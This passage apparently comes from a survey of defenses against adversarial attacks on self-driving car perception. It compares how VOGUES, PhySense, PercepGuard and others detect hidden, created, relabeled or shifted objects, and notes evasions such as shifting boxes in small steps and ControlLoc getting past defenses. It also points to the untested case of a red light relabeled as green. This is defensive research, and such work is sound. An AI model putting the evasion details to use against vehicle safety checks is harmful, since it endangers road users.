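A check for physically impossible movement could catch a cruder hijack. In the earlier example, one false box gave a car a sideways velocity of 9 metres per second within a thirtieth of a second. That is an acceleration of 270 metres per second squared, far beyond what a car can achieve. But by the same calculation, an ordinary 5-pixel error in the box would produce about 40 metres per second squared. The check would have to allow such errors, and an attacker could try to stay within its limit by moving the box in smaller steps.

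*VOGUES* (2024) is a defense specifically against tracking attacks. It reconstructs an object's components separately from the detector and tracker, and a recurrent network checks whether the components behave consistently over time. In its own digital and physical tests, it detected 96.78% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.29%. Attackers who knew about it needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier tracking attacks. These results do not seem to hold for systems that track many objects, given its 95% false-alarm rate in the ControlLoc tests.

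### Which errors each defense covers

The table shows which errors each defense's main tests covered, along with the later results for ControlLoc. A dash means these tests did not cover the error.

| Defense | Hiding | Creation | Relabeling | Box shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker | Certified | – | – | – |
| PBCAT | Tested | – | – | – |
| PercepGuard | Not applicable | Some displayed pictures | Tested | Usually evaded by ControlLoc |
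| SCEME | Tested | Tested | Tested | – |
| PhySense | – | – | Tested | Usually evaded by ControlLoc |
| VOGUES | – | – | – | Tested, but unusable with many objects |
| Language-model agent | – | – | Case studies | Case study |

The tests of PercepGuard, SCEME and PhySense do not include a red light relabeled as green. The checks would have little evidence of the change, since red and green lights have the same size and movement and both are normal at a junction. Their texture might differ slightly, but PhySense has no class for red or green lights.

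Other road users could provide better evidence. If the cars in the next lane are waiting and traffic is crossing, the light is probably not green. PhySense's interaction cue is similar, but it covers only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A second traffic light without a patch, as in the Karlsruhe tests, is more direct evidence. A car at an empty junction with a single light has neither kind of evidence.
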